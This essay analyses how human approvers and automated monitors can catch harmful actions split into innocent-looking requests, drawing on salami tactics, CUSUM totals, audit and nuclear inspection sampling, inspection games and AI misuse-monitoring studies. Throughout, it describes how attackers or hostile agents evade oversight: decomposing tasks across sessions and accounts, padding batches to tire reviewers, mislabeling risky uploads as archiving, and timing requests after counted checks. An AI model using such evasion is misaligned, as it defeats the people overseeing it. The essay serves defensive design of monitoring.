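The best-known name for this method comes from Hungarian politics. In the late 1940s, the Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed that he had defeated his rivals by getting them to abandon one part of their own party after another, "cutting them off like slices of salami". *Salami Tactics* (2021), a study of how states expand without starting a major war, tells the story. (The historian Norman Stone thinks that one of Rákosi's opponents may have coined the phrase.)

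In "The Art of Commitment," a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling explains the tactic with the example of a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in the water, then stands up, then wades, going a little deeper each time his parents stop to think. He never does anything very different from what they have just allowed.

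Schelling argues that every commitment has a threshold below which nobody enforces it, and that the threshold is usually unclear. If a minor breach shades into a major one, an intruder can begin "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and escalate from there. He can say it was an accident if someone objects, and he has a precedent if nobody does.

Approvals create precedents too. If the accountant let the agent share one folder with a contractor in May, she needs a reason to refuse a similar request in June. An "always allow" rule approves similar requests without asking her.

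According to *Salami Tactics*, a defender should accept a loss if fighting back would lose more than it could save, counting both the present slice and any later ones. An approver who considers one request at a time leaves out the later ones. Refusing a payment of 900 saves at most 900 and means a delay and an annoyed supplier, so it may hardly seem worth the trouble. Refusing looks much more worthwhile if forty similar payments will follow.

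The comparison with international politics has limits. A government that loses a strip of territory knows it has lost something, whereas the accountant may not know that anything is wrong. But the agent has to ask before it acts, while states that use salami tactics act first and leave the rival to respond. The accountant can therefore stop the next harmful request just by refusing it, if she recognises it.

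Schelling suggests that a defender who can't enforce every detail should sometimes react unpredictably, like someone who places "an occasional booby trap" at random. In an approval system, this could mean an unannounced review of everything one requester has done recently, a form of the sampling that the next section covers.

In accounting fraud, the slices are small sums. The textbook example is a programmer who rounds down the interest on thousands of bank accounts and keeps the fractions of a cent. A more ordinary version gets around a signing limit. If any payment over 1,000 needs a manager's signature, an employee can split a false invoice for 5,400 into six payments of 900. The manager never sees them, and a clerk who checks each payment against the limit finds nothing wrong.

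### Why careful reading isn't enough

The small payments differ from the shared folder of contracts in the first section because each payment of 900 is a sixth of the loss. Copying the contracts to an internal folder leaks nothing by itself, and neither does giving a consultant access to the folder, but the two steps together leak the contracts.

If a harmful act is split well, the accountant cannot tell its pieces from ordinary requests. Honest colleagues ask to copy files and share folders every week, so such a request gives her no evidence either way. In signal detection theory, her sensitivity to these pieces is zero. To stop 84% of them, she would have to refuse 84% of the ordinary requests that look the same.

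Smaller batches help against padding but can make splitting harder to notice. If the copy and the access request appeared on the same list, the accountant might see the folder's name twice and wonder why. If they arrive as separate prompts four weeks apart, she has to remember the first one, and she may never have seen it if a colleague approved it. A company that breaks up its batches should therefore keep some way of looking at related requests together.

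Real attackers don't always split a task this neatly. Some of the pieces look odd by themselves, and a careful approver can catch those.

### A running total

When the harm adds up, as with the payments, a program can catch it by keeping a running total. One common version is

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the amount of payment number t, and k is an allowance that represents normal spending. The program adds each payment to the total and subtracts the allowance. It never lets the total fall below zero, so a supplier can't build up credit by charging little for a year. Statisticians call this a CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, and factories use it to detect when a machine is slowly drifting out of adjustment.

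Suppose the allowance is 600 and the alarm goes off when the total passes 1,500. Every payment below is within the signing limit of 1,000.

| Payment | Amount | Total paid, including this one | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 300 |
| 2 | 900 | 1,800 | 600 |
| 3 | 900 | 2,700 | 900 |
| 4 | 900 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 900 | 4,500 | 1,500 |
| 6 | 900 | 5,400 | 1,800 (alarm) |

If the program runs before the money leaves, it stops the sixth payment, but the company has already lost 4,500. The signing limit alone would not have stopped any of the payments.

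This version has a weakness, because small payments lower the total. A payment of 300 after each payment of 900 would return it to zero. The company can fix this by letting t count weeks instead of payments, so that x(t) is the full amount the supplier received in week t. An extra 300 then raises the total, and at 1,200 a week the alarm goes off in the third week.

Even the weekly version limits theft but doesn't prevent it. A thief who takes exactly 600 a week never sets off the alarm. Over n weeks, the most anyone can take without setting it off is 1,500 + 600n, or 32,700 in a year. The company could add a second total with a yearly limit, or ask why this supplier has an allowance of 600 at all.

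Honest suppliers set off the alarm too. A plumber who spends five weeks on a big repair and bills 950 a week takes the total to 1,750. If the company raises the alarm level to 3,000, the plumber won't set it off until the ninth week, but the payments of 900 won't be stopped until the eleventh. Like changing an approver's criterion, changing the alarm level can only reduce false alarms by increasing misses, or the reverse.

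### What to total over

The company also has to decide which payments belong in the same total. If it keeps a separate total for each supplier, a thief can invent five suppliers and split the theft among them. If it puts all payments into one total, normal variation hides the theft. Suppose forty suppliers' weekly bills vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 300. Their combined bill has a standard deviation of about 1,900 (300 × √40). A theft of 900 is three times the standard deviation for one supplier, but less than half the standard deviation for all forty combined.

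Totals by bank account, or by the employee who added the supplier, would catch some invented suppliers, since a thief may have only one or two accounts to receive the money. A company can keep several kinds of total at once, but each adds its own false alarms. If each of forty totals has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each month, the accountant will get at least one false alarm in about a third of months.

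The same problem limits checks on requests to AI services. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that grouping requests too narrowly can let a split task pass, while grouping them too broadly can make unrelated honest requests look like an attack.

### Split tasks given to AI models

An AI company acts as an approver when its model decides whether to answer a question. In a decomposition attack, a user who wants help with a forbidden task splits it into questions the model will answer, then combines the answers.

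Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, gave an early demonstration of how a person can split a harmful task between two models. The person gives the difficult but harmless parts to a capable model with good safeguards, and the easy but malicious parts to a weaker model without them. Such combinations produced insecure code, hacking scripts and manipulative posts much more often than either model alone. Training the capable model to refuse harmful requests more reliably wouldn't solve the problem, because that model never has to produce anything harmful.

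*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) summarises a real case that Anthropic reported in 2025. Attackers used Claude Code against about thirty targets worldwide and hid the operation by giving the agent small tasks that looked like ordinary defensive work. Anthropic recognised the attack by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

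*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues that that kind of detection requires a record that outlasts a single conversation. Several groups have since built monitors that keep such a record.

### Monitors that read the whole sequence

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, keep something like a running total of abilities rather than money. Experts first list the components each known kind of attack needs. After every session, a model marks which components the assistant provided, and software merges the marks from all of one user's sessions. The software raises an alarm when the user has collected a set share of the components for any attack.

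They tested this on 336 scenarios. A monitor that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks, and one that judged the merged record caught 75.0%. If half of the scenarios were harmless, their other figures imply that false alarms rose only from about 2% to about 4%. A third monitor, which kept only the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's history, caught 72.0%. The test was too small to show whether this monitor is worse than the one that judged the merged record.

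The software never removes a mark, so harmless sessions can't lower the merged record the way small payments lowered S. But this also means that someone who uses an assistant honestly for years could gradually collect many of the components on the list, and a test with 336 scenarios can't show how many false alarms that would cause. The method also misses any attack the experts didn't think of. Isak and Dressman assume that each attacker keeps to one account.

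Brown and colleagues dropped that assumption. They built attacks that spread a hacking task over several accounts and hid them among ordinary conversations. Their monitor puts similar conversations from different accounts into groups. When a group contains enough mildly suspicious conversations, a second model reads them together. Most requests never reach the second model, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

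With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, this monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks while refusing 1.47% of the harmless conversations. A monitor that read each conversation separately caught about 55% at the same false alarm rate. The improvement is modest, and Brown and colleagues report that it shrinks as harmless traffic grows. At a false alarm rate of 1.47%, the monitor would refuse about 400 harmless conversations in a stream of 27,200 harmless and 272 harmful ones.

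*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared monitors within a single conversation, allowing each to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations. A monitor that saw only the agent's current message caught 78.4% of the split tasks, while one that read the whole conversation up to that point caught 95.6%.

| Test | Caught when judging pieces separately | Caught when judging them together | Harmless cases flagged |
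|---|---|---|---|
| Isak and Dressman, one user's sessions | 44.6% | 75.0% | About 2% and 4% (estimated) |
| Brown and colleagues, several accounts | About 55% | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| Pramod and colleagues, one conversation | 78.4% | 95.6% | At most 10% |

In many of this benchmark's conversations, the agent did something plainly harmful several steps before it reached the user's final goal, so even a monitor with no memory could notice. The 78.4% is therefore evidence that people and programs often split tasks imperfectly. It is only weak evidence against the argument that nobody can catch a well-split task one piece at a time.

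The monitors also often raised alarms at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues measured how often the first alarm came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the user's goal. The monitor that read everything and judged the overall intent raised its first alarm in that window in only 17% of the split tasks. A monitor that read the same text but judged only the agent's latest action did so in 43%, and the best monitor did so in 50%. Nearly all of the badly timed alarms came before the first harmful step.

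An early alarm is better than a late one, but when it comes, the approver doesn't yet have much reason to refuse the step. If the monitor stops the agent for copying contracts to an internal folder, the accountant will probably see nothing wrong and overrule the monitor. After a few such alarms, she may overrule it out of habit.

Judging the agent's latest action also worked better against prompt injection. The monitor that judged overall intent did about as well as chance, because it reacted to the planted instruction whether or not the agent obeyed it. The monitor that judged the latest action caught 99.7% of these attacks at the 10% limit. A reviewer should therefore use the history to understand a request, but base the decision on the request itself.

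A 10% false alarm rate is far too high for most workplaces. When the researchers lowered the limit to 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type had no usable setting with the model they tested most. They also used a language model to write the conversations, including the results of the agent's actions, so the rates could be quite different in real work.

### Splitting and padding together

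A requester can put harmless requests between the pieces of a split act. Each piece is acceptable on its own, so the padding hides the connection between them rather than a harmful request. If the accountant checks the agent's last twenty operations before she approves the consultant's access, she finds only renamed invoices, because the agent copied the contracts sixty operations earlier.

Pramod and colleagues tested a mild form of this by inserting a harmless request, with probability one half, between each pair of consecutive steps in a split task. The share of attacks caught fell for every monitor, but only by one to five percentage points. In Isak and Dressman's test, extra harmless sessions made little difference to any of the three monitors.

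Those results are encouraging for software that can read or store the whole history, but they may not apply to people, who can't reread hundreds of lines before each decision. One harmless request in every second gap is also very little padding compared with a month of an agent's ordinary work. Brown and colleagues used much more padding, and both of their monitors caught fewer attacks when the harmless traffic increased from 10 conversations per harmful one to 100.

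The accountant needs a clear description of each request to find a padded item, but to find a split act she needs a record of which earlier requests involved the same folder, supplier or person, however long ago they were made. A search by folder would show the copy and the access request together and leave out the invoices.

*Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes useful checks for reviewing such a history. A model checks whether the agent's actions still fit the task the user approved, whether sensitive information is going to an untrusted destination, and whether the agent has gained privileges without authorisation. The second check would find the contracts if somebody had marked them as sensitive.

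### Showing an approver the combined effect

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a screen that does this work for the approver. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A note from a supplier contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a report, then asks to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file has an unremarkable name.

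The researchers' screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, repeats the user's restriction word for word and names the exact file and recipient. Above the buttons, one statement gives the combined effect: the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor. The statement links to the recorded steps, and the approver decides whether this breaks the restriction. The information comes from a log of what the agent's tools did, so the agent can't make its actions look better than they were.

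In the experiment described earlier, 80 people each used one of four screens and made 960 decisions in total. For each screen, 120 of the decisions were about unsafe requests.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Comprehension score |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 (55.0%) | 57.1% |
| Exact details of the action | 52 (43.3%) | 67.9% |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 39 (32.5%) | 76.7% |
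| Same facts, with the combined effect stated | 29 (24.2%) | 81.7% |

Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points from the first screen to the last, and 22.5 of those points came from giving people more facts. The rest of the drop came between the last two screens, which arranged the same facts differently. After adjustment for task type, task length and request order, the difference between those two screens was −7.9 points (95% credible interval −19.7 to 3.8). The new arrangement probably helps, but the data are also compatible with no effect or a slightly harmful one.

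The statement didn't clearly help more when the harm depended on earlier steps, although it should have if it helps because people no longer have to connect the steps themselves. For requests whose harm depended on earlier steps, people approved 29 of 80 with the log and 22 of 80 with the new screen. The drop was similar for requests that were visibly wrong by themselves, from 10 of 40 to 7 of 40. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either screen, perhaps because one sentence is too short to explain a long chain.

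Long histories didn't obviously make people who used the log worse at catching unsafe requests. They approved 20 of 60 unsafe requests in workflows with 12 steps, about the same share as overall. But 12 steps is short compared with the history of an agent that performs 100 operations at the end of every month.

The participants were unpaid, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance. Half of the requests were unsafe. People miss a larger share of harmful requests when such requests are rare, so an accountant using the best of these screens would probably approve more than 24.2% of the unsafe requests she received in ordinary work.

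### The monitor behind the screen

The statement on the screen is useful only if the software first finds the connection. The researchers tested this detection separately, without human participants, on 120 unsafe and 120 harmless requests. The monitor labels each request "allowed", "violation" or, when its records are incomplete, "unknown". It flagged 107 of the unsafe requests as violations (89.2%), labeled six "unknown" and missed seven. It did better on requests that were visibly wrong by themselves (38 of 40 flagged) than on those whose harm depended on earlier steps (69 of 80).

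The researchers also let the monitor block requests without asking anyone. In 120 runs where someone tried to mislead the agent, the number of unsafe actions that went through fell from 52 to 6 with one agent and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks.

On the 120 harmless requests, the monitor gave five false alarms and answered "unknown" twice. That looks good when half of the requests are unsafe. If only one in 100 were unsafe and the rates stayed the same, then out of 10,000 requests the monitor would stop about 94 of the 100 unsafe ones and about 580 harmless ones. Someone would have to sort through roughly six harmless requests for each unsafe one, and could easily start approving them all.

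The researchers removed parts of the monitor one at a time to see which mattered. Without its record of which files came from which, it caught 60.0% of the cases that depended on earlier steps, down from 86.2%. Without any record of earlier steps, it caught 20.0%. Removing the comparison with the user's instructions reduced the figure to 37.5% and raised false alarms from 5 in 120 to 15 in 120. General warnings about sensitive actions therefore worked much less well than checking what this user had forbidden.

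Missing records also caused problems: when the monitor had records of only some of the agent's activity, it caught 63.8% of these cases. Because it also blocked anything it couldn't assess, the agent finished only 76.7% of its harmless work. Before relying on such a monitor, the accountant's company would have to check that its file storage records both copies and changes of access. If it logged only copies, the monitor couldn't connect the contracts in the shared folder with the consultant who can now open that folder.

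## What partial checking can catch

The accountant rarely has time to examine all 100 operations closely. She could skim them all, or examine a few closely and approve the rest unread. Her chance of catching the upload depends on which she does and, if she examines only a few, on how she picks them.

### Random samples

Suppose a batch contains N items, r of them harmful. The accountant picks n items at random and recognises any harmful item she checks. If C(N, n) stands for the number of ways to choose n items from N, then C(N − r, n) of those samples contain nothing harmful. Her chance of drawing at least one harmful item is therefore

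1 − C(N − r, n) / C(N, n)

With one harmful item among 100 and ten checks, this comes to 10%. Random checks do much better when there are more harmful items to find:

| Harmful items among 100 | Chance that 10 random checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95 |
| 5 | 42% | 45 |
| 20 | 90% | 13 |

Nuclear inspectors can rely on samples because a thief usually has to tamper with many containers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, gives an example in its statistical manual for inspectors (IAEA, 1982). If 360 containers hold an average of 0.375 kg of plutonium each, a thief who wanted 8 kg would have to empty about 21 of them. Inspectors who checked 48 containers at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that had been emptied. If the thief needed only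 one container, inspectors would have to check 342 for the same chance of finding it.

The accountant's problem is like that last case. One upload is enough to leak the contracts, so a random sample would have to include almost every request for her to be confident of finding it.

### Plans designed for accidental defects

Factories have long decided whether to accept a delivery by inspecting a random sample of the items. If few are defective, the factory accepts the whole lot, and otherwise it sends the lot back. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, explains that the factory and its supplier first agree on the largest share of defective items that a lot may contain. Returned lots are expensive, so the supplier has a reason to keep quality up.

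Checking a sample works for screws because a few bad ones do little damage. A buyer who tolerates 2% defective screws wants the sampling plan to accept a lot with 1%. The accountant's list also has 1% harmful items, so a plan with the same tolerance would be working as intended if it let the upload through.

Accidental defects also tend to have a common cause. A worn tool spoils many screws, so ten good screws from a batch of a hundred are evidence that the other ninety are good. But when somebody deliberately adds a harmful upload to a batch of routine renames, checking ten of the renames gives no evidence about the upload.

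Some plans also reduce checking when the other party has a good record. An international standard for audits and inspections, ISO (2022), defines low, middle and high levels of trust, with smaller samples at higher levels. This is sensible with an honest supplier, but an attacker could behave well for months to earn a smaller sample.

Under the IAEA's manual, unlike in ordinary acceptance sampling, a single defect counts as detection. The inspectors then have to find out how far the problem goes, for example by checking every item in the group. An approver who finds one harmful request should likewise hold the whole batch. The magistrate in Uxbridge did the opposite when he replaced two failed applications with two others and approved the rest.

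### Five minutes for 100 requests

A check can miss the harm, and a quick check is more likely to miss it. Suppose the accountant has 300 seconds in total, and that after t seconds on a harmful item, the chance that she has recognised it is 1 − e^(−0.05t). This means she has roughly a 5% chance of noticing the problem in each second, if she hasn't already.

If she spends 3 seconds on every item, she has a 14% chance of catching the upload. If she spends 30 seconds on each of ten random items, she has a 10% chance of drawing the upload and a 78% chance of recognising it if she does, so her overall chance of catching it is 8%. Skimming every item works better because additional seconds on the same item help less and less. By the thirtieth second, she would probably have noticed the problem already.

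But she may need some time just to understand what an item is. Suppose this takes 5 seconds, during which she can't recognise anything. Three seconds per item then catch nothing at all:

| How she spends 300 seconds | Chance of catching the upload | The same, if she needs 5 seconds to understand an item |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds on all 100 items | 14% | 0% |
| 30 seconds on 10 random items | 8% | 7% |
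| 30 seconds on the 10 most consequential items, if the upload is among them | 78% | 71% |

The numbers 0.05 and 5 are invented, and nobody has measured the real values for approvers, but the comparison still shows how much depends on the minimum time an approver needs to understand an item. If an employer allows less than that for each item, the time it pays for is wasted.

With the 5-second minimum, her best option when picking at random is to spend about 18 seconds on each of 17 items, which catches the upload only 8% of the time. Which items she checks therefore matters much more than how many. Without the minimum, examining the ten most consequential items beats skimming if the upload is among them more than about 18% of the time (0.14 ÷ 0.78). With the minimum, examining those ten beats the random sample if her choice is better than chance.

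But people may disagree about which items are the most consequential. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Emre Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, who labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might take. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Real people might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers, but two careful accountants could easily choose different items as the ten most consequential.

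If the agent pads the batch with another 100 renames, the accountant has 1.5 seconds for each item, and skimming catches the upload 7% of the time instead of 14%. The renames don't change her top ten. To push the upload off that list, a hostile agent would need to submit harmless requests that look more consequential, which are harder to find in an ordinary month.

### Sampling in proportion to the stakes

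If a reviewer always checks only the top ten items, the eleventh is never inspected. Auditors use a method that is more likely to select large items but can still select smaller ones. Kenneth Stringer, of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, presented early results on this method in 1963, according to *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*.

The auditor draws individual dollars rather than invoices, then examines the whole invoice each dollar belongs to. An invoice for $10,000 is therefore a hundred times as likely to come up in a given draw as one for $100.

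Suppose one invoice holds 30% of the total value. The chance that ten independent random draws of a dollar all miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the auditor has about a 97% chance of examining it. If she had picked ten of the 100 invoices at random, the chance would have been 10%. In practice, auditors often select dollars at fixed intervals, which guarantees that they examine any invoice worth more than the interval.

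The accountant's list includes file operations, which have no price, so she would have to give them points. If each of the 99 routine operations gets 1 point and the upload gets 42, the upload has 30% of the points and she examines it with probability 97%. Padding weakens this method, because 900 more renames at 1 point each would cut the upload's share to 4% and the probability to 34%. She could prevent that by giving renames no points, but then she would never check one.

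The method also holds up against a thief who knows about it. The IAEA's manual asks how inspectors should divide their checks when a thief will pick the weakest spot, and the answer is to make the number of checks in each group proportional to the material it holds. One of its examples is a uranium plant from which somebody might want to take 1,500 kg. These are three of its seven groups:

| Items in the group | Uranium per item | Items checked | Share of items checked |
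|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 20 kg | 470 | 3.9% |
| 47,760 | 5 kg | 475 | 1.0% |
| 2,770 | 0.43 kg | 3 | 0.1% |

If a thief takes the full amount from one group, inspectors miss the theft about 5% of the time. If the thief takes only a fraction f of that amount from a group, inspectors miss that part with a probability of about 0.05^f. The fractions add up to 1, so multiplying these probabilities always gives about a 0.05 chance that inspectors miss every part. The thief therefore gains nothing by moving the theft to another group or dividing it among several.

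All of this depends on the stated values being right. Stringer's method assumes that errors are overstatements, such as a customer's debt recorded as larger than it is. An understated item is less likely to be selected, and an item with a stated value of zero never will be, so auditors have to examine zero-value items separately.

A hostile requester has reason to understate how risky its requests are. If the agent labels the upload as ordinary archiving and the software gives it 1 point, the accountant's chance of examining it drops from 97% to about 10%, the same as in a random sample. The points therefore have to come from something the agent doesn't control, such as a program that checks where the files are going.

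Keeping some checks for items that look safe also helps. In *Preventing the Importation of Illicit Nuclear Materials in Shipping Containers*, Wein, Wilkins and colleagues modelled how a port could best divide a limited inspection budget, and concluded that better security requires testing containers from trusted shippers too. If the accountant examined the eight most consequential operations and two of the other 92 at random, each of those 92 would have about a 2% chance of being checked. That would do little to stop the upload, though it might discourage some people from trying.

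### One large theft or many small ones

A thief can also choose how many items to use. The IAEA's safeguards glossary distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a country takes a significant quantity of material in a single action, from protracted diversion, in which it takes a series of small amounts.

Suppose the accountant who received the false invoice for 5,400 in the previous section phones the supplier about ten of her 100 operations, picked at random. She has a 10% chance of finding the false invoice if the thief submits it as one payment, but a 48% chance of finding at least one false payment if the thief splits it into six of 900, so splitting is a mistake against this kind of check. The IAEA's manual likewise assumes that nuclear thieves do best to falsify as few items as possible, each by as much as possible.

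Sampling by value removes the advantage of putting the false amount into a single large payment. If the forty payments total 54,000, the false ones make up 10% of the value whether there is one or six, so ten draws have a 65% chance of finding at least one.

Splitting becomes attractive when a check can't detect a small piece. An inspector might tip a container to feel whether its weight roughly matches the records, which would reveal an empty container but not one missing a tenth of its contents. In the uranium plant, a thief who takes everything from each container has to empty 75 of them. If the quick test misses losses under 20%, the thief can instead take just under 20% from each of about 375 containers, and the 470 quick checks will find nothing.

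The inspectors can respond by measuring some containers more precisely. They need only 96 precise measurements for a 95% chance of catching this thief, because many more containers are falsified. At the extreme, the thief could take an eighth of a kilogram from each of the 12,000 containers. No single measurement would then stand out from ordinary measurement error, and the inspectors would have to look at the total.

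The agency's inspectors may not use totals enough. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* (Krieger, Bevill and colleagues, 2023) explains that the agency's sampling plans assume a separate test of each item. The paper examines the effect of adding a test on the combined differences in a group, which is better at detecting small falsifications spread over many items.

*Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) extends the analysis to thefts spread over time. If it doesn't matter when the inspector detects the theft, and the measurement errors follow bell curves, the best test uses only the sum of the results from all periods. If early detection matters, the inspector should be ready to raise an alarm before the last period, as the running total in the previous section allows.

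When a harmful action is split across several requests, an approver who checks only some of them can catch it if a single piece is recognisable on a careful read. Someone who leaks one contract a week still sends a file outside the company each time, so every extra request gives the approver another chance to notice. If each request looks proper even after a careful check, she needs to review the requests together instead of checking more of them individually.

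### When the risk of getting caught deters

Checks can prevent a harmful action even when they would probably miss it, because a requester who fears getting caught may not try it. Mathematicians study this with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may break the rules. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) sets out a simple version for arms control.

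Let g be what the requester gains from undetected cheating, b the penalty if the inspector catches them, and p the chance of that. Behaving honestly gains nothing and costs nothing. Cheating is worth (1 − p)g − pb on average, which is negative when

p > g / (g + b)

To deter cheating, the inspector has to catch more than half of it if the penalty equals the gain, but only more than 10% if the penalty is nine times the gain. If the accountant checks 10 of 100 requests perfectly, she is right at that 10% threshold. If she spends 30 seconds on each check and recognises the harm 78% of the time, her overall chance of catching it is 8%, and the penalty has to be about twelve times the gain.

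Avenhaus applies the same reasoning to ticket inspections in Munich, where a newspaper reported in 1997 that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. A passenger without a ticket saves the fare but risks a fine. If the fare is 3 and the fine is 60, checking one passenger in twenty makes paying and dodging equally expensive on average. In the model, the fines would then cover the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus suggests that the actual fines fell short partly because habitual fare dodgers learned to recognise the inspectors in time.

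False alarms weaken deterrence, since a requester who may be punished anyway has less reason to be honest. If an honest requester has a chance α of a mistaken penalty of f, the chance of detection needed to deter a harmful action rises to (g + αf) / (g + b), where g is the gain from going undetected and b is the penalty for being caught. With a gain of 1, a penalty of 9, and a 10% chance of a mistaken penalty of 5, the required chance of detection rises from 10% to 15%.

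#### Checks that the requester can count

Inspectors also lose some of their advantage if the other side can see how many checks remain. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) builds on a game by the mathematician Melvin Dresher, in which an inspector spreads a fixed number of visits over a longer period and the other side can count them.

Cheating is easier to get away with when the cheater knows whether an inspection has already happened. Suppose an inspector can visit a factory on only one of two days, and the factory gains 1 from undetected cheating and loses 1 if the inspector catches it. If the factory can't observe the visits, the inspector can choose the day by tossing a coin, and cheating then gains nothing on average. If it can observe them, it can wait and cheat on the second day if the inspector came on the first. The inspector then does best by visiting on the first day with probability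 one third, but the factory still gains a third on average.

An agent might learn which requests the accountant checks from how long she takes to answer or from the questions she asks. If she always checks exactly ten a day, the agent can wait until the tenth check and then submit a harmful request without risk of it being checked. It would be better for the software to give each request an independent 10% chance of being checked. She would still check ten requests per hundred on average, but the agent could never be sure that no more checks were coming.

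Announcing the policy can help, as long as nobody reveals which items will be checked. Von Stengel (2016) finds that when the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other party obeys the rules as long as the inspector has inspections left. Without that commitment, the other party sometimes cheats. The accountant's company could tell its staff and suppliers that it examines one request in ten, provided it really does.

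### When deterrence fails

A check deters only a requester who has something to lose and takes it into account. If the penalty b is zero, the threshold g / (g + b) is 100%, so only a check that always works would deter them.

If an outsider steals an employee's password for a single theft, canceling the password afterward is little penalty because the thief has no further use for it. Suspending a hijacked agent hurts the company that uses it more than the person who planted the instructions. An agent that makes an honest mistake isn't weighing gains and penalties. Employees and regular suppliers are the most likely to be deterred because they have jobs and contracts to lose.

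Research on smuggling reaches a similar conclusion about attackers who have a lot to gain. *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight* models whether a country could deter terrorists by inspecting only some arriving containers. It finds that partial inspection could work in theory but may not in practice. Unless the country can retaliate severely against the attackers, it probably has to inspect every container to deter them.

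The threat also has to be believable. *Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons* points out that a country might not carry out its threat after an attack, and an attacker who expects this won't be deterred. A company has the same problem if it threatens to suspend its finance agent at the end of the month, when forty suppliers are waiting to be paid.

Penalties can also be low by accident. On many approval screens, a refusal only sends the request back, and the agent can try again with different wording. Suppose the accountant has a 78% chance of refusing the upload each time, independently of earlier attempts. The upload then has a 71% chance of being approved within five attempts. A refusal for suspected harm should therefore do more than return the request. For example, it could pause the agent until somebody has looked at its other work.

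If nothing deters the requester, checking helps only when the accountant recognises the harmful item before she approves it. If she checks one request in ten at random, she will approve the upload at least nine times out of ten.

### A reviewer who tires

The calculations so far assume that the accountant's tenth check is as good as her first. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan simulates a reviewer who gets worse with each request. A program, which Turan calls the guard, gives every action a risk score from 0 to 100, allows those with low scores and sends the rest to the reviewer. After ℓ requests, the reviewer's chance of recognising a dangerous action is

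R(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of requests exceeds its capacity, C. Each further request lowers the chance of a correct decision by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 50% after 50 requests and reaches 20% after 65.

If the guard sends too few actions, it lets dangerous ones through itself. If it sends too many, the reviewer tires and approves them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* reports that the best share to send was well below 100% at every capacity tested:

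| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These shares would be far too high for most workplaces. By Turan's labels, even a perfect guard would have blocked or sent to a person 83 of the 125 actions in the simulation (66%). If only one item in 100 were harmful, a perfect guard could stop a much smaller share.

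Turan also simulated padding a single malicious action with harmless ones, with a reviewer whose capacity is 25 requests. If the guard sends 88% of the harmless actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions produce 44 requests. The malicious action is then the 45th request, 20 beyond the reviewer's capacity, and it passes 40% of the time. With much more padding, this rises to 80%.

When the guard sends the reviewer only 26% of the harmless actions, the attack needs a larger batch to succeed. The malicious action never passes with fewer than about 100 harmless ones, but it passes 10% of the time at around 110 and 80% by about 250. These figures assume that the guard sends the malicious action to the reviewer. A guard that sends fewer actions is also more likely to let a well-disguised malicious one through without review.

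Turan states plainly that the fatigue curve behind all these results is an assumption. Nobody fitted the two-point decline, the capacity or the 20% minimum to real reviewers. The finding that extra requests can make a system less safe follows from the assumption that they tire the reviewer. If the reviewer's reliability stayed the same, sending everything to the reviewer would be the safest policy in the model.

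The simulated reviewer also starts out too accurate, as Turan acknowledges, because real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, while the simulated reviewer starts at 100%. The formula also treats every request as equally tiring and doesn't let the reviewer recover, although a short break or a run of easy renames might help. Turan proposes a study to fit the curve to real people. Without one, a company has no basis for setting its own limit at 25 requests, or for sending 64% of actions to a person.

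## Deciding what may share a batch

In the accountant's original list, the agent chose which 100 operations to submit together and wrote the line describing each one. A hostile agent could hide the upload among renames and call it archiving. A designer therefore has to decide who puts a batch together and whose descriptions the approver reads. Lawmakers have faced this problem for more than two thousand years, because a bill can contain many measures that people accept or reject with one vote.

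### Laws against combined bills

Roman politicians could pass unpopular laws by joining them to popular ones, as Marshfield describes in *Against the Single-Subject Rule for the Citizen Initiative* (2026). The lex Caecilia Didia, a law of 98 BC, banned the practice. It also required politicians to publish a bill three market days before the vote. According to the study *La lex Caecilia Didia*, the Senate could annul a law that broke these rules.

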